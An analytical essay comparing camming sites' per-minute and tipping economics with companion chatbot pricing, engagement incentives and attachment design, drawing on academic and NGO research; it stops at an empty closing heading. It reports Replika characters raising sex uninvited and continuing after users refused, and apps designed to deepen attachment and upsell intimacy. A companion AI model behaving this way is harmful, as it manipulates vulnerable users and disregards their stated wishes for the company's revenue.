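# Per-minute camming and companion chatbots: how far the comparison of incentives holds

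## How camming sites and companion chatbots charge for company

Camming is live sexual or intimate performance by webcam, which customers pay for by the minute or in tips. The first sites opened in the mid-1990s, according to Fairwork's *Platform Sex Work* (2025), a study of working conditions on four sex-work sites. About 190,000 people streamed on one site, Chaturbate, during eleven weeks in late 2021 and early 2022.

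A companion chatbot is a program built around a lasting character and a relationship with its user rather than a task. Companion chatbots and camming sites both sell company through a screen. Critics of the chatbots have compared the two businesses, arguing that a seller who earns more when customers stay and grow attached has a reason to make them do so. How far the comparison holds depends first on what each business charges for.

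### Premium and freemium camming

Performers, the people on camera, usually work as independent contractors. They earn a share of what customers spend rather than a wage. *Beyond winner-take-all* (Jokubauskaitė, 2026) is a doctoral thesis based on platform data, four years of fieldwork at trade events and 43 interviews. It sorts the sites into two groups by how they charge.

On a premium site, such as LiveJasmin or Streamate, the open chat stays fairly tame. A customer who wants more pays by the minute for a private show, a session for one customer or sometimes a small group. This is metered billing, in which the price rises with use. The customer is paying partly for sex and partly for attention. LiveJasmin's management stresses the "human relationship" between performer and customer, and Fairwork describes the sites as places where people produce and consume emotional labour as well as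 sexual labour. Emotional labour means managing one's own feelings, and the customer's, as part of paid work.

Anyone can watch the open rooms on a freemium site, such as Chaturbate, Bongacams or Stripchat, for free. In Jokubauskaitė's sketch of a typical visit, someone clicks a banner on a free pornography site, confirms being over 18 and lands on a homepage of live thumbnails. The site ranks these by a formula that on some sites counts hours streamed. The room they enter may already have thousands of people in it. Their name appears in grey in the chat, which shows everyone that they have not yet bought tokens, the site's currency. A menu lists what tips will buy. A single tip of a certain size sets off the performer's sex toy in a certain pattern, and the performer removes a piece of clothing once the room's combined tips reach a target. Shridhar likens these targets to crowdfunding.

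The two models overlap. Freemium sites may also offer private shows on request, and MyFreeCams, one of the older sites, doesn't fit neatly into either group. But a customer pays from the first minute of a private show, whereas he can watch an open room for hours without paying.

Most people in the open rooms watch without paying. Chaturbate's owner has said that about 1 in 200 viewers tip, a figure that Jokubauskaitė repeats from earlier research. Over two-thirds of tips go to 10% of streamers, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Behind the lens* (2025). In the two weeks that Jokubauskaitė tracked, the top 1% of earners took almost a quarter of all tips, and the bottom half together took less than 1%.

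Premium sites can depend just as heavily on a few customers. The founder of Paxum, a company that pays out performers' earnings, told Jokubauskaitė that Streamate might have one client who spends $10,000 where another site has a hundred who spend $100 each. People in the trade call such big spenders whales. A handful of regulars, customers who return to the same performer, can supply much of that performer's income.

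### Where a customer's money goes

On sites that use tokens, customers pay before they get any company. The camming site CAM4 sells tokens in packages, and each token costs less in a larger package. Performers are paid at a fixed rate. CAM4's guide for performers, *What's The Difference Between Gifts, Tips and Tokens?*, gives the rate as one dollar for ten tokens, whether the tokens came from a tip, a virtual gift or a private show.

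The site sells tokens at one price and redeems them at another, so neither the customer nor the performer sees its share directly. For Chaturbate, both prices are available from consumer sites, though neither source is official. DatingScout's *How much does Chaturbate cost in the UK?* lists 200 tokens at $20.99, or about ten and a half cents each, and Dating Site Spot's *Chaturbate Token Cost (2025)* puts the performer's rate at five cents. On those numbers, the performer receives a little under half of the money, and the fraction would rise if the customer bought in bulk at a discount. Customers see tokens on the screen and have to convert them to dollars themselves. Dating Site Spot advises them to work out the price per minute in dollars before going private, and to decide beforehand when to stop.

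Payout shares are hard to compare across the industry because the public figures come piecemeal from performers and company help pages, and the chapter on payout rates in *Beyond winner-take-all* is under embargo until March 2027. The public figures are still enough to follow one payment.

Suppose a customer spends $100 on private shows at Streamate. The card payment goes through a processor that accepts adult businesses, such as CCBill or Segpay. These firms charge high fees because mainstream processors are reluctant to serve the trade. Ms Caitlyn Brooks, a Streamate performer, told Jokubauskaitė that she makes 35% on a client whom the site sends her, so she would get $35 and the site would keep $65. The site may then have to pay part of its $65 to an affiliate, which is a blog, review page or other website that refers customers for a commission. Camming sites cannot advertise through Google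 or Meta, and many of their customers arrive through affiliates. An affiliate typically gets 20 to 25% of what the customer spends, often for as long as that customer keeps spending.

Performers can also be affiliates, whom the site in effect pays to advertise it. Brooks said she makes "an additional 40%" on clients she brings in herself, which would raise her share to $75 if both percentages apply to the same spending.

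On some sites, up to half of performers stream from studios, businesses that provide a room, a camera, fast internet and training. Studios often take 50 to 70% of the performer's earnings, according to earlier research reported by Jokubauskaitė. If a performer's share of a customer's $100 were $35, they would keep between $10.50 and $17.50 after the studio's cut. This is a rough estimate, since it applies a general range to one performer's rate.

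Other products and sites split the money differently. The highest commission that workers reported to Fairwork, which surveyed 79 people and interviewed 34, was 70% of earnings. By contrast, CAM4 promises performers 80% when fans pay for a monthly club by credit card, and less when they pay in tokens, according to its *Fan Club Billing FAQ for Performers*.

Performers have to cover their costs out of their share. Fairwork found that costs took an average of 25% of earnings, and that clients could have a payment reversed afterwards, which workers could do little to contest. Performers on camming sites also reported long stretches of unpaid waiting, since the customer's charge starts only when the show does.

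iWantEmpire, a site that sells video calls with people, charges for at least five minutes even if the call is shorter, and rounds any part-minute up to a whole one, according to its *Video Calling*.

### What makes a chatbot a companion

A general assistant such as ChatGPT usually just answers the user's questions, while a companion chatbot also stores what the user said last week and brings up subjects without a prompt. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), a guide written for the advertising trade, describes the product as a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible replies, to which the company adds a description of the character, a store of memories about the user and a set of human-seeming cues. Court papers about Character.AI, one of the largest services, listed typing indicators, programmed pauses and a voice that says "um" and "uh".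 These cues make it easier to take the output for a person's but, as Rijo points out, do not make the answers more useful.

The companion chatbot Kindroid, for example, offers a character with long-term memory whom the user can text, phone or see on a live video call, according to its App Store listing. The character "can even reach out first" with a message, a selfie or a call, and the user decides how often.

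California and New York have both defined companion chatbots in law. California's definition, in Rijo's account, covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. New York's narrower definition requires a system to retain information between sessions to personalise the exchange, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Both definitions depend on how the program works rather than what its maker calls it, and both exclude customer-service bots.

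### How companion apps charge

Viewers on camming sites mostly pay by the minute or by tipping. Companion apps charge in more ways, and a single app often combines several.

The simplest pricing model is the flat subscription, a fixed monthly price however much the user talks. App Pricing Lab's *Kindroid*, a tracker of Apple's listed prices, recorded Kindroid's basic subscription at $15.99 in July 2026, with more expensive tiers at $28.99 and $68.99. The basic plan costs $13.99 on the web and includes unlimited text messages, according to AI Companion Picker's *Kindroid Review 2026*. Character.AI charges $9.99 a month for its paid tier. A subscriber who writes for five hours a night pays no more than one who writes only on Sundays, although every reply adds to the company's computing costs.

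Fewer than 5% of users across the category subscribe, according to research by the ad-quality firm Deepsee.io that Rijo cites. That is still a far larger share than Chaturbate's 1 in 200, although the comparison is inexact because the first figure is for subscribers and the second is for viewers who tip.

Subscription companies track three measures that are easily confused. Engagement is how much people use the service, in minutes, messages or sessions. Retention is the share of users who come back, or keep paying, after a given time. Churn is the share of subscribers who cancel in a given period. If a company starts March with 1,000 subscribers and 80 of them cancel by the end of the month, its monthly churn is 8%. Someone who opens the app twice a month and never gets round to cancelling has very low engagement but still counts as a retained subscriber and pays the full price.

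Credits bring back charging by use, since the user buys or earns a currency inside the app and spends it as they go. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) tested five popular companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) from sign-up to cancellation and found such a currency in all five, alongside subscriptions. A small app called Affiny publishes an unusually complete price list. A short text message costs one coin and a longer, richer one costs three. A live voice call costs half a coin per second, so a minute costs as much as thirty short messages. New users get 200 free coins, enough for a call of between six and seven minutes.

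In-app purchases are one-off sales on top of whatever else the user pays. App Pricing Lab lists Kindroid's prices as $11.49 for 100 "selfie credits", which buy generated pictures of the character, and $3.49 for room for one more character. In the apps that Rauh and colleagues tested, users could buy items for the character or better generated content, and in Linky they could spend the app's currency on random draws of cards, some rarer than others. These purchases are more like tips on a camming site than a private show, because the user pays for a single event rather than for time.

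Advertising costs the user no money, because the advertiser pays. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement every time the researchers opened a chat. Other firms sell space inside the conversation. One of them, Kontext, raised $10 million in April 2025 to place advertisements in AI apps, Rijo reports. Kindroid, by contrast, lists "No ads" among its selling points.

Voice and video come closest to the private show, because some companies sell them by the minute. MemoryLane, a small service that pairs family recordings with a spoken AI companion, sells extra time in packs of 10 minutes for $4.99, 40 for $14.99 and 75 for $29.99, or between 37 and 50 cents a minute. Unlike a typical camming site, it counts only the companion's spoken replies, so a user who talks at length and gets short answers uses little of the allowance. Purchased minutes never expire.

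Kindroid's pricing is less clear. Its live video calls are sometimes described as costing credits by the minute, but the company's App Store listing gives no such price and mentions only that some features need a subscription. The review site AI Companion Picker describes calls on the standard plan as unlimited but also lists an allowance of one million audio credits a month. It equates the free plan's 5,000 characters of audio with about five minutes. If that estimate is roughly right and one credit buys one character of speech, the monthly allowance would last about 1,000 minutes, and the 500,000 extra credits that the App Store sells for $14.99 would come to about three cents a minute. A heavy caller would then pay a flat fee for roughly the first sixteen hours each month and pay by usage after that.

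None of this money goes to a person who does the talking. The nearest thing to a performer's share is the in-app currency that Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot give to users who build popular characters. On a camming site, the customer's payment is split among several people with separate interests, while on a companion app it goes to the company that runs the character, minus any app store fee.

| Form of charge | Who gets the money | For what | When the charge stops |
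|---|---|---|---|
| Private show | Site, performer, often a studio and an affiliate | Each minute with the performer | When the show ends, sometimes after rounding up or a minimum charge |
| Tip in an open room | Same as for a private show | A request, a shared target or thanks | At once; watching stays free |
| Flat subscription to a chatbot | Chatbot company | A month or year of access | When the user cancels and the paid period runs out, however little the user talks |
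| Chatbot credits | Chatbot company | Each message, picture or other use | When the user stops using paid features |
| One-off in-app purchase | Chatbot company | An item, a picture pack or an extra character | At once |
| Chatbot voice or video time | Chatbot company | Time on the call, or only the companion's speech | When the call ends or the companion falls silent |
| Advertising in a chatbot | Chatbot company and advertising firms | The user's attention, which advertisers buy | The user pays nothing; advertisers stop paying when the user leaves |

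## The view that companion chatbots repeat the incentives of camming

If a private show costs $3 a minute, a customer who stays for twenty minutes instead of ten spends $60 instead of $30. The performer and the site both earn more when he stays longer, and they earn again if he comes back. People who think companion chatbots repeat the incentives of camming argue that anyone who earns from a customer's time or gifts will learn to lengthen the visit and deepen the attachment, whatever either side intends. The same argument would apply to a phone line that charges by the minute.

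This can happen without anyone being cynical. A performer may be fond of their customers, and a customer may know what he is paying for. But performers who are good at making people want to stay earn more, so they carry on and others copy them, while those who are bad at it earn little and tend to leave. Jokubauskaitė found a high turnover of performers on the freemium sites, especially Chaturbate, where many people give up after a few sessions. If the argument is right, the performers who make a living will mostly be those whose customers stay, even though nobody chose them for that reason.

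Like the performers, the sites gain when a customer grows attached enough to spend more, though it matters little to them which performer he is attached to. Their income comes mainly from a cut of performers' earnings, partly because mainstream brands refuse to advertise next to adult content. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam put that cut at between 35 and 65%.

### How a passer-by becomes a regular

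Most of what researchers know about how performers win regulars comes from the performers themselves. For the doctoral dissertation *Sex Cam Modeling*, Patella-Rey (2021) interviewed 31 people, all but one of whom had performed on camera. Patella-Rey had also worked as a performer, which made recruiting easier. Most of the interviewees had been camming for over a year and lived on the income, so the sample largely misses people who tried it only briefly. The dissertation gives them all pseudonyms.

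Visitors to an open room may not see much sex. Performers often stay clothed for much of their time on camera, and some announce that they have only come on to chat or play games. They run raffles that get viewers talking to each other as well as to the performer. One interviewee, Charlee Bentham, said that a good room has "a little community" in it. That gives viewers a reason to come back, because after a few visits other people in the room may know them too.

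The performer's memory also helps. If a customer mentions on Monday that he is starting a new job, and the performer asks on Thursday how it went, he gets something no recording could give him. This takes the performer a few seconds and perhaps a line in a notebook.

A viewer may pay to have the performer to himself. Some performers let a viewer start a private session in the middle of a public show, which Patella-Rey compares to a stripper taking a client to a back room for a lap dance. Others book private sessions in advance so that they don't have to interrupt their public shows.

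Studios may teach performers how to make a private show last. In Vice's *What It's Actually Like to Be a Full Time Cam Girl*, someone who had taken a studio's training course described staff who teach performers what clients like and "how to keep people in a quiet room with you". This is one person's account, but studios take a share of performers' earnings, so they have their own reasons to want longer shows.

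Between shows, many performers message customers through the day on apps such as Snapchat or Kik. Some use services that charge customers for texts and calls and keep a share of the money. A performer may have one-to-one contact with the same regular several days a week. According to Patella-Rey, live shows are only a small fraction of most performers' work. Leena Sativa went through her notifications as soon as she woke up and said "there's always someone asking for something". A regular may also pay in advance for a custom clip, a short video that the performer records to his instructions.

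Each of these steps makes the next one easier. The performer learns more about the customer and has more to sell him. The customer also has more to lose by leaving, since a new performer would know nothing about his job, his divorce or what he likes. Economists call this a switching cost, and it grows with every conversation.

Regulars are worth this trouble because so few viewers pay. At Chaturbate's rate of one tipper in 200 viewers, a room of 40 usually has none, and a performer with a small audience can't make a living from one-time visitors. Persuading one paying customer to return every week may well be worth more than attracting another hundred people who watch for free.

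### Why the connection has to seem real

Recorded pornography is plentiful and free, so people who pay for camming presumably want something a recording lacks. Hallie Charms, another of Patella-Rey's interviewees, thought camming had stayed profitable because nobody can pirate "a sense of reciprocal attraction and affection".

In *Camming*, a book based on interviews, a survey and web analytics, the sociologist Angela Jones (2020) calls what these customers want "embodied authenticity". The customer believes that he is dealing with a real person who is enjoying the exchange too. This belief directly affects income, because a customer who suspects that the performer is bored or working from a script has little reason to pay more for the show than for a recording.

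Jones sees the authenticity as at least partly real, since many performers enjoy the work and the screen makes both people feel safe enough to be themselves. If anything, this strengthens the argument about incentives, because a performer who means some of what they say will usually be more convincing than one who means none of it.

Customers sometimes pay a great deal without seeing anyone undress. According to *Maximizing Your Slut Impact*, a guide by a performer who quit in 2017, the highest earner on MyFreeCams was at one time a non-nude model who made over a million in a year. Her customers were clearly paying for something other than nudity, though we can't conclude from one outlier that it was attachment, since she may simply have been very entertaining. Patella-Rey's list of what performers sell starts with sexual arousal and also includes companionship, intimacy, emotional support,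 attention and the appeal of following a minor celebrity.

Elizabeth Bernstein, a sociologist who studied in-person sex work, coined the term bounded authenticity for this sort of connection, which is real but limited by the terms of payment. After a private show ends, neither performer nor customer has to answer the other's late-night messages or remember their birthday. Bernstein argued that this limit is part of the attraction for many customers, because they want warmth without obligations. Violet Vi, whom Patella-Rey interviewed, described her relations with viewers as a kind of friendship, except that these friends "see you naked", and called it "a weird dynamic".

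The limit on how close a customer can get isn't fixed. A performer who answers messages all day lets the customer further into their life than one who logs off at midnight, and will probably earn more from him. If the performer lets him in too far, they give away company they could have charged for and have less time to themselves. They do best financially by offering as much closeness as they can bear while still charging for it. On the view that chatbots repeat camming's incentives, anyone who sells company faces the same pressure.

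Patella-Rey's interviewees tended to resist generalizations about their work, saying that their experiences varied and that most norms had exceptions. Nearly all of the 31 were performers, and only two described themselves as viewers, so the interviews' evidence about customers' feelings is mostly what performers believed those feelings were.

### What the sites reward

Interviews can't establish how common these habits are across a whole site. Jokubauskaitė and two colleagues tried to collect data on whole sites by scraping, which means using a program to collect data from web pages automatically. They ran the program every half hour from 3 November 2021 to 16 January 2022 to save the complete homepage listings of Chaturbate, Bongacams, MyFreeCams, Streamate and LiveJasmin, and it succeeded in 3,136 of 3,560 runs. It recorded each performer's position on the page and, on the three sites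 that displayed it, the number of viewers, but no pictures or video. The LiveJasmin data were incomplete because about four in ten runs picked up only the top 251 performers.

A high position is valuable because people mostly choose from the top of a list. On Chaturbate, fewer than 3% of streamers reached the top 50 even once in the eleven weeks, compared with over 13% on MyFreeCams and almost a quarter on LiveJasmin. Chaturbate performers who had reached the top 50 drew almost 83 times as many viewers as the rest. The ratio was about seven on MyFreeCams and about two on Bongacams. The researchers couldn't tell how much a high rank attracts viewers and how much it results from having them, but thought that each probably increases the other.

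Performers who streamed more ranked higher on Chaturbate and Bongacams, where customers mostly tip, as would be expected if sites rewarded performers simply for being available. They ranked lower on LiveJasmin and MyFreeCams, and on Streamate streaming time had little connection with rank. The table compares these results, all from Jokubauskaitė, with the sites' or performers' own accounts of what ranking depends on.

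| Site | Main way of charging | Average sessions per performer | Performers who streamed more | What is said to raise a performer's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaturbate | Tips | 20 | Ranked higher | Tips, according to online discussions; the site gives no information |
| Bongacams | Tips | 21 | Ranked higher | Earnings, time online and video quality |
| MyFreeCams | Tips, with some features of a premium site | 29 | Ranked lower | Earnings |
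| Streamate | By the minute | 35 | Showed no clear pattern | Ratings, earnings, hours, sound and video quality, and share of time in private shows, according to online discussions |
| LiveJasmin | By the minute | 73 | Ranked lower | Using the site's features, joining contests and drawing in customers with teaser clips |

Even on Chaturbate, where hours and rank are linked, sixteen of the twenty highest-ranked performers had streamed only once. Many of the sixteen brought large followings from social media or OnlyFans.

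Most of the sites seem to reward performers for earnings, and not all of them reward keeping the camera on. Streamate may also reward time in private shows, which is the closest thing in the table to a reward for making customers stay. If attached customers spend more, a formula based on earnings will move their favourite performers up the page, where more people will find them, even if it doesn't measure attachment.

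Jokubauskaitė calls this way of managing people "experimental". Chaturbate leaves performers to discover what makes viewers tip, rather than telling them how to behave with customers, and gives the ones who succeed a better place on the page. This is probably the best support in the camming research for the idea that the incentive works whatever anyone intends. The site can end up favouring performers who foster attachment even if its managers have never thought about attachment.

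Niels van Doorn and Olav Velthuis had earlier studied how performers cope with the rankings, including in their discussions on online forums. According to Jokubauskaitė's account of their work, performers felt they had to be patient and stay online in the hope of moving up. Velthuis and van Doorn argued that rankings had made camming winner-take-all, and that sites use their secret formulas to compete with one another. The scraped data support them best on Chaturbate, though even there Jokubauskaitė prefers "winner-take-most". On three of the five sites, patience wasn't associated with a higher rank.

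Sites that charge by the minute may have less need for a homepage that rewards loyalty, because returning customers can go straight to the performers they like. Jokubauskaitė suggests that notifications, published schedules and matching performers to customers' tastes may matter more on these sites than general rank. That would help explain why a group of LiveJasmin performers worked almost every day even though they got little help from the ranking. But many of them probably worked in studios with fixed hours, so their schedules don't prove that they were serving regulars.

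### Two weeks of tips on Chaturbate

A high rank isn't the same as a good income. In *Visibility in the shadows*, Jokubauskaitė and Peeters (2024) came closer to measuring income. For two weeks in July 2022, they scraped the tips customers gave in public shows on Chaturbate, along with each performer's rank, audience, gender label and tags (keywords that describe a show). They also mapped which performers received tips from the same customers.

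Besides finding that a tenth of earners received over two-thirds of tips, they found that tips correlated strongly with audience size and homepage rank. This seems to count against the view that attachment drives tipping, because a performer can't get to know several thousand viewers personally. But a few devoted regulars might still be paying most of the tips in each large room. The correlation is compatible with that, and also with a room of thousands of strangers in which a few passing viewers tip.

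The smaller rooms support the argument better. Jokubauskaitė and Peeters found that some performers earned substantial sums without ranking high. They also found niches, marked out by gender labels and tags, where audiences were smaller and more often consisted mainly of "whales", loyal viewers who spend heavily. *Visibility in the shadows* (2026), a journal article from the same research, describes these niches as a sustainable way to find an audience but a precarious way to earn, because performers often rely on so few people. Only a small group of performers, mostly women, took in anything like a living wage from tips.

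Suppose a performer earns $500 in a week, including $200 from each of two regulars. If one regular leaves, the performer loses 40% of that income. The performer therefore has a financial reason to spend ten minutes of a quiet day sending him a friendly message, however sincere it is. He also has some power over the performer, since he can take his money elsewhere.

But the tip data can't show why the biggest tippers pay. A man who tips $200 may be in love with the performer, showing off to other viewers, or buying something from the menu. The scraper also covered only public shows, so it missed private ones, where one customer's spending matters most.

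Neither the interviews nor the scraped data measured what customers feel. Performers say regulars come back for the connection, and the spending in small rooms fits their account. It's reasonable to believe them, but none of these studies followed customers over time to see whether those who grew more attached went on to spend more.

### From performers to programs

If the argument about camming is right, it extends easily to companion chatbots. Companion apps have some counterpart to every stage by which a performer turns a casual viewer into a regular: free entry, stored memories, unprompted messages and paid extras. The company also has a similar reason to lead users through those stages.

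For a user with a flat subscription, the argument has to depend on retention rather than extra hours of talk. Someone who has grown attached to a character is less likely to cancel and may be more willing to upgrade. The argument applies more directly to credits and paid extras.

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, explain in detail how this incentive could harm users. They compare companion apps to gambling machines, dating apps and social media, but their reasoning applies easily to camming. In their account, lonely people want to feel better, and companies compete to keep them as customers. These interests align up to a point, since people tend to stay with a service they value. They diverge when deeper attachment stops being good for the user but remains good for the company.

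A man might subscribe to a companion chatbot for $15 a month after a breakup. In the first month, talking to it makes him feel better, and the company has a satisfied customer. By the sixth month, he might be happier if he deleted the app and called his friends, but the company would then lose his subscription. Muldoon and Parke call this tension the engagement–wellbeing paradox. In the extreme case, a company can profit by prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve.

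They also describe "emotional upselling loops", in which an app offers basic conversation for free and charges for romantic or sexual content, or for a character with more personality. The more attached the user becomes, the more he may want the paid content. In one example, users received an audio message with the text "Feels a bit intimate sending you a voice message for the first time", and had to pay to hear it. This looks very much like the move from an open room to a private show, since both involve a personal invitation that costs money to accept.

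The term "cruel companionship" comes from "cruel optimism", the literary theorist Lauren Berlant's term for an attachment to something that promises a good life but gets in the way of one. For Muldoon and Parke, a companion chatbot can become the object of such an attachment. It rewards a user with constant affirmation when he confides in it, until he relies on the app to manage his moods and finds it hard to stop. He is also the only one who can get hurt, since the chatbot has no needs or feelings, and the company can change the character's personality or add a new charge without asking him. As he spends more time with the chatbot, he may get less practice at dealing with people, which is harder, and so find the app even more attractive.

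Muldoon and Parke's argument about gender comes especially close to camming. They think companies often design companions to fit an old idea of feminine service, as always available, attentive and unwilling to argue. Subscription tiers then let users buy more intimacy step by step. In their account, a program takes over emotional labour that women have usually done. A performer on a camming site can refuse a request or end the show, whereas a chatbot refuses only when the company has built it to.

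*Cruel companionship* is a work of theory that describes what the incentives encourage companies to do and gives examples of companies that appear to be doing it. It doesn't measure whether attachment makes users pay more or become lonelier. Its authors accept that companion chatbots may help some people, and they don't think every user will become dependent. They leave out general assistants such as ChatGPT because the financial incentives behind those products are different.

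Some of the examples are stronger than others. The paid voice message fits the argument closely, since someone must have decided to charge for intimacy. Muldoon and Parke also cite a study of Google Play reviews that found roughly 800 reports of Replika characters bringing up sex uninvited and continuing after users told them to stop. This may be a crude attempt to sell the romantic version of the app, but it is a poor way to keep users. A camming performer who ignored a regular's wishes like this would probably lose him.

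Their evidence of attachment has a similar complication. In early 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, briefly removed erotic role-play from the app. Some users were so upset that the moderators of Reddit forums about Replika felt they had to post suicide prevention information. Muldoon and Parke take such distress as a sign that design for attachment works, and it does suggest that some users were deeply attached. But Luka removed something those users badly wanted, so other pressures can evidently outweigh the incentive to keep users, at least for a while.

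Muldoon and Parke reproduce Replika advertisements from 2022 and 2025 and accuse its maker, Luka, of explicitly targeting vulnerable people, including lonely men and people who had suffered childhood trauma. Advertisements can't show how the chatbot behaves after someone signs up. If their reading is right, though, Luka was looking for customers who were especially likely to become attached, whereas a camming performer in an open room has to identify such customers through individual conversations.

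Muldoon and Parke expect advertising to make matters worse. They write that companion apps now earn most of their money from subscriptions, but that the companies hold detailed records of users' emotional lives and could sell advertisers a place in the conversation. Character.AI left that possibility open in its pitch to investors when it was raising $150 million in 2023. Because advertisers pay for attention, an extra hour of talk would then bring in money even from a user who never subscribes, much as an extra minute does in a private show.

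## The view that a trained model can hold a customer more strongly than a person can

Even if a camming performer and a companion app both earn more from attached customers, the app may be better at getting customers attached. A performer gets tired, turns down requests, has a life outside work, learns only from their own customers and has limited hours to sell. A company can use millions of other people's conversations to adjust the replies of a chatbot's trained model, and the chatbot is available at all hours. On this view, comparing chatbots to camming makes them sound less worrying than they are, because the comparison assumes a seller with human limits.

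The argument is about ability, not motive. A company with the same incentive as a performer could do more harm by acting on it more effectively. But the argument relies on performers having much more freedom than some of them have, and some of the limits on performers may help them keep customers.

### Tiredness and refusal

A performer who streams for 30 hours a week and has 20 regulars could give each of them at most an hour and a half a week. When the performer logs off, a customer has to stop even if he wants to continue, and he may go to bed or ring a friend. A companion chatbot will keep answering him through the night.

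When the performer a customer is attached to is offline, he can go to another. Human Rights Watch's *I Learned How to Say No* (2024), an investigation of webcam studios in Colombia, cites a performer-run website that counted 953 women streaming and available on LiveJasmin in May 2024. Someone who wants company can therefore buy it from a camming site at any hour. A performer's need for sleep probably limits a customer's attachment to one person more than it limits his time on the site.

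For many customers, price must limit the time they spend in private shows more than the performer's stamina does. Five hours at $3 a minute would cost $900, and a flat chatbot subscription removes that per-minute limit.

When a performer turns down a request, the customer learns that the other person has wishes too, and he can accept that or leave. Muldoon and Parke worry that someone used to a chatbot, which refuses only what its company wants it to refuse, may find people harder to put up with.

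But a performer's ability to refuse may also be part of what keeps customers. The customers Angela Jones described wanted to believe that the performer was enjoying the exchange, and this is easier to believe of someone who could have said no. Customers who feel this way may get bored with a chatbot that agrees to everything, though a company could respond by making the character moodier or harder to please.

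A performer's own interests can also work in the customer's favour. Suppose a regular has started borrowing money to pay for private shows. The performer might tell him to stop, because they like him or because they want him to still be able to pay next year. They have no duty to, and many wouldn't. In a companion app, nobody in the conversation can take his side against the company, and the program will suggest that he spend less only if the company has built it to do so.

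### Studios where refusing is difficult

Many performers can't refuse as freely as this. Human Rights Watch and two organisations led by sex workers interviewed 55 webcam models in four Colombian cities in October 2023 and February 2024. All of them said they had chosen to do webcam work. They also said they had felt surprised, deceived or misled about conditions such as pay, the acts studios expected and whether they could keep their accounts if they left.

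Many of the performers described pressure or coercion from studio managers to give performances they did not want to give. Several said their studio had told them that refusing a request or taking a break, even to drink water, would reduce their earnings or make them lose the account. Some reported pressure to stream for 18 hours without a break.

The camming sites' rules make such threats more believable. Bongacams, LiveJasmin and Stripchat publish limits on how long a performer may be off camera, from no time to 15 minutes with an away message. Chaturbate told Human Rights Watch that its limit was 30 minutes, but the researchers couldn't find the policy and the company didn't supply it. Bongacams confirmed that it uses automated tools, including AI, to detect when performers are off camera. Few of the performers knew how a break or a refusal affected the number of viewers a site sent them,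 so they had few ways to check what a manager told them.

Human Rights Watch warns that its interviewees do not represent all Colombian models, because it sought a varied group through sex workers' networks and referrals. But it believes the interviews covered dozens of studios, so a few bad employers are unlikely to account for the findings. Much of the academic research on camming covers independent performers or doesn't make clear whether studio workers took part. Anyone who relies on that research will tend to overestimate performers' freedom to refuse.

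To the customer, a coerced performer may seem much like a chatbot, since both are available for very long hours and agree to nearly everything. A manager who watches the video feeds has the same reason as a chatbot company to prevent refusals. The ability to refuse therefore depends on who controls the work as well as on being human.

Even so, coercion has drawbacks as a way to get compliance. It harms performers, who may quit or tell a researcher what happened. Human Rights Watch asked the sites to inspect studios, guarantee breaks and forbid managers to agree to a performance on a performer's behalf, but did not ask for a ban on the industry. The Colombian government has been working on rules for the industry since 2024, according to an AFP report in the Latin Times. A company can make a chatbot more compliant by changing the program, without giving any worker a grievance to report.

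### A limit on every copy at once

Central control can also protect customers. In 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, as Giella recounts in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The company could apply that change to every character without needing performers to agree, and without the risk that some would continue in private for the money.

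A camming site has a harder job, because it has to get thousands of performers and studios to follow its rules. Human Rights Watch found that studios often keep a performer's account after the performer leaves and give it to someone new, which helps them get round the site's identity checks. Several of the adults interviewed had started in studios before they turned 18, some of them on the account of an adult who had left. The sites already had rules against this, but studios controlled who sat in front of the camera.

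A company still needs a reason to impose a limit. Character.AI acted while parents and lawmakers were accusing it of failing to protect children, and it called its measures "more conservative than our peers", which suggests that competitors hadn't gone as far. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI later settled several lawsuits over claims that it had pushed teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. The company could also have loosened its limits for everyone just as quickly. So the reply is right that a chatbot company can protect its users more reliably than a camming site can, but users depend on that one company choosing to do so, or on someone forcing it to.

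### Learning from millions of conversations

A performer learns by trying things. If they have 40 regulars and start ending every show by asking about the customer's plans for tomorrow, they may get a sense of whether this brings people back. But with so few customers, they can't tell a small effect from luck.

A large company can detect small changes in customer retention that a single performer cannot. Suppose it gives 50,000 users a chatbot that says goodnight as before and another 50,000 a chatbot that also asks about tomorrow. A month later, 40% of the first group and 41% of the second are still using the app. That gap is about three times the typical difference that chance would produce between groups of this size, so the company can be fairly confident that the question helps keep users. A performer with 40 regulars could not detect the same effect, because one percentage point of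 40 is less than half a person.

The company can then give the better version to everyone and test another small change the following week. Each change might be too slight for users to notice, but fifty of them could add up. Companion companies therefore have the means to find out what keeps people talking, though whether they train their chatbots to do it is a separate question.

Performers are less isolated than this suggests. They swap advice on forums and publish guides, and some studios run training courses. Camming sites can also watch what happens in every room, and the "experimental" management that Jokubauskaitė described on Chaturbate is a similar way of finding out what works.

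A camming site can't give one performer's charm to all the others. Another performer has to notice what works, copy it and do it well, and may not want to. This is probably the best argument for the view that the comparison with camming understates the problem, because a chatbot company can spread a successful habit to thousands of conversations overnight, which even a studio with complete control over its workers can't do.

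Such tests measure average effects, so a message that keeps slightly more people overall may still annoy a particular user. A good performer will notice that a customer hates being asked about tomorrow. Companion chatbots with long-term memory can also adapt to individuals, but it isn't clear that they do so better than a performer who has known a customer for three years.

### Company without scarcity

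Performers have few hours to sell, so they have to choose who gets them, and the biggest spenders usually get the most. A chatbot company pays for computing with every reply, but it can serve a million people at once, including those who spend nothing, so it doesn't have to choose in the same way.

According to a filing by the US Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, Character.AI had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent an average of two hours a day on the service (reported in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). At $3 a minute, two hours a day with a performer would cost $360, or about $10,800 a month, which hardly anyone could pay for long. The chatbot may or may not hold any one user more strongly than a performer would, but it can reach people who could never have afforded a performer's attention, including teenagers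 whom camming sites are supposed to turn away.

Scarcity can also increase attachment. Someone who gets ten minutes with a popular performer may feel chosen and plan his evening around the performer's next show. A chatbot user knows the character will be there tomorrow, so he has less reason to hurry back. A company can imitate some of this scarcity, for instance with a daily limit on free messages, but the user may well realise that the wait is artificial.

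### Who controls the companion's memory

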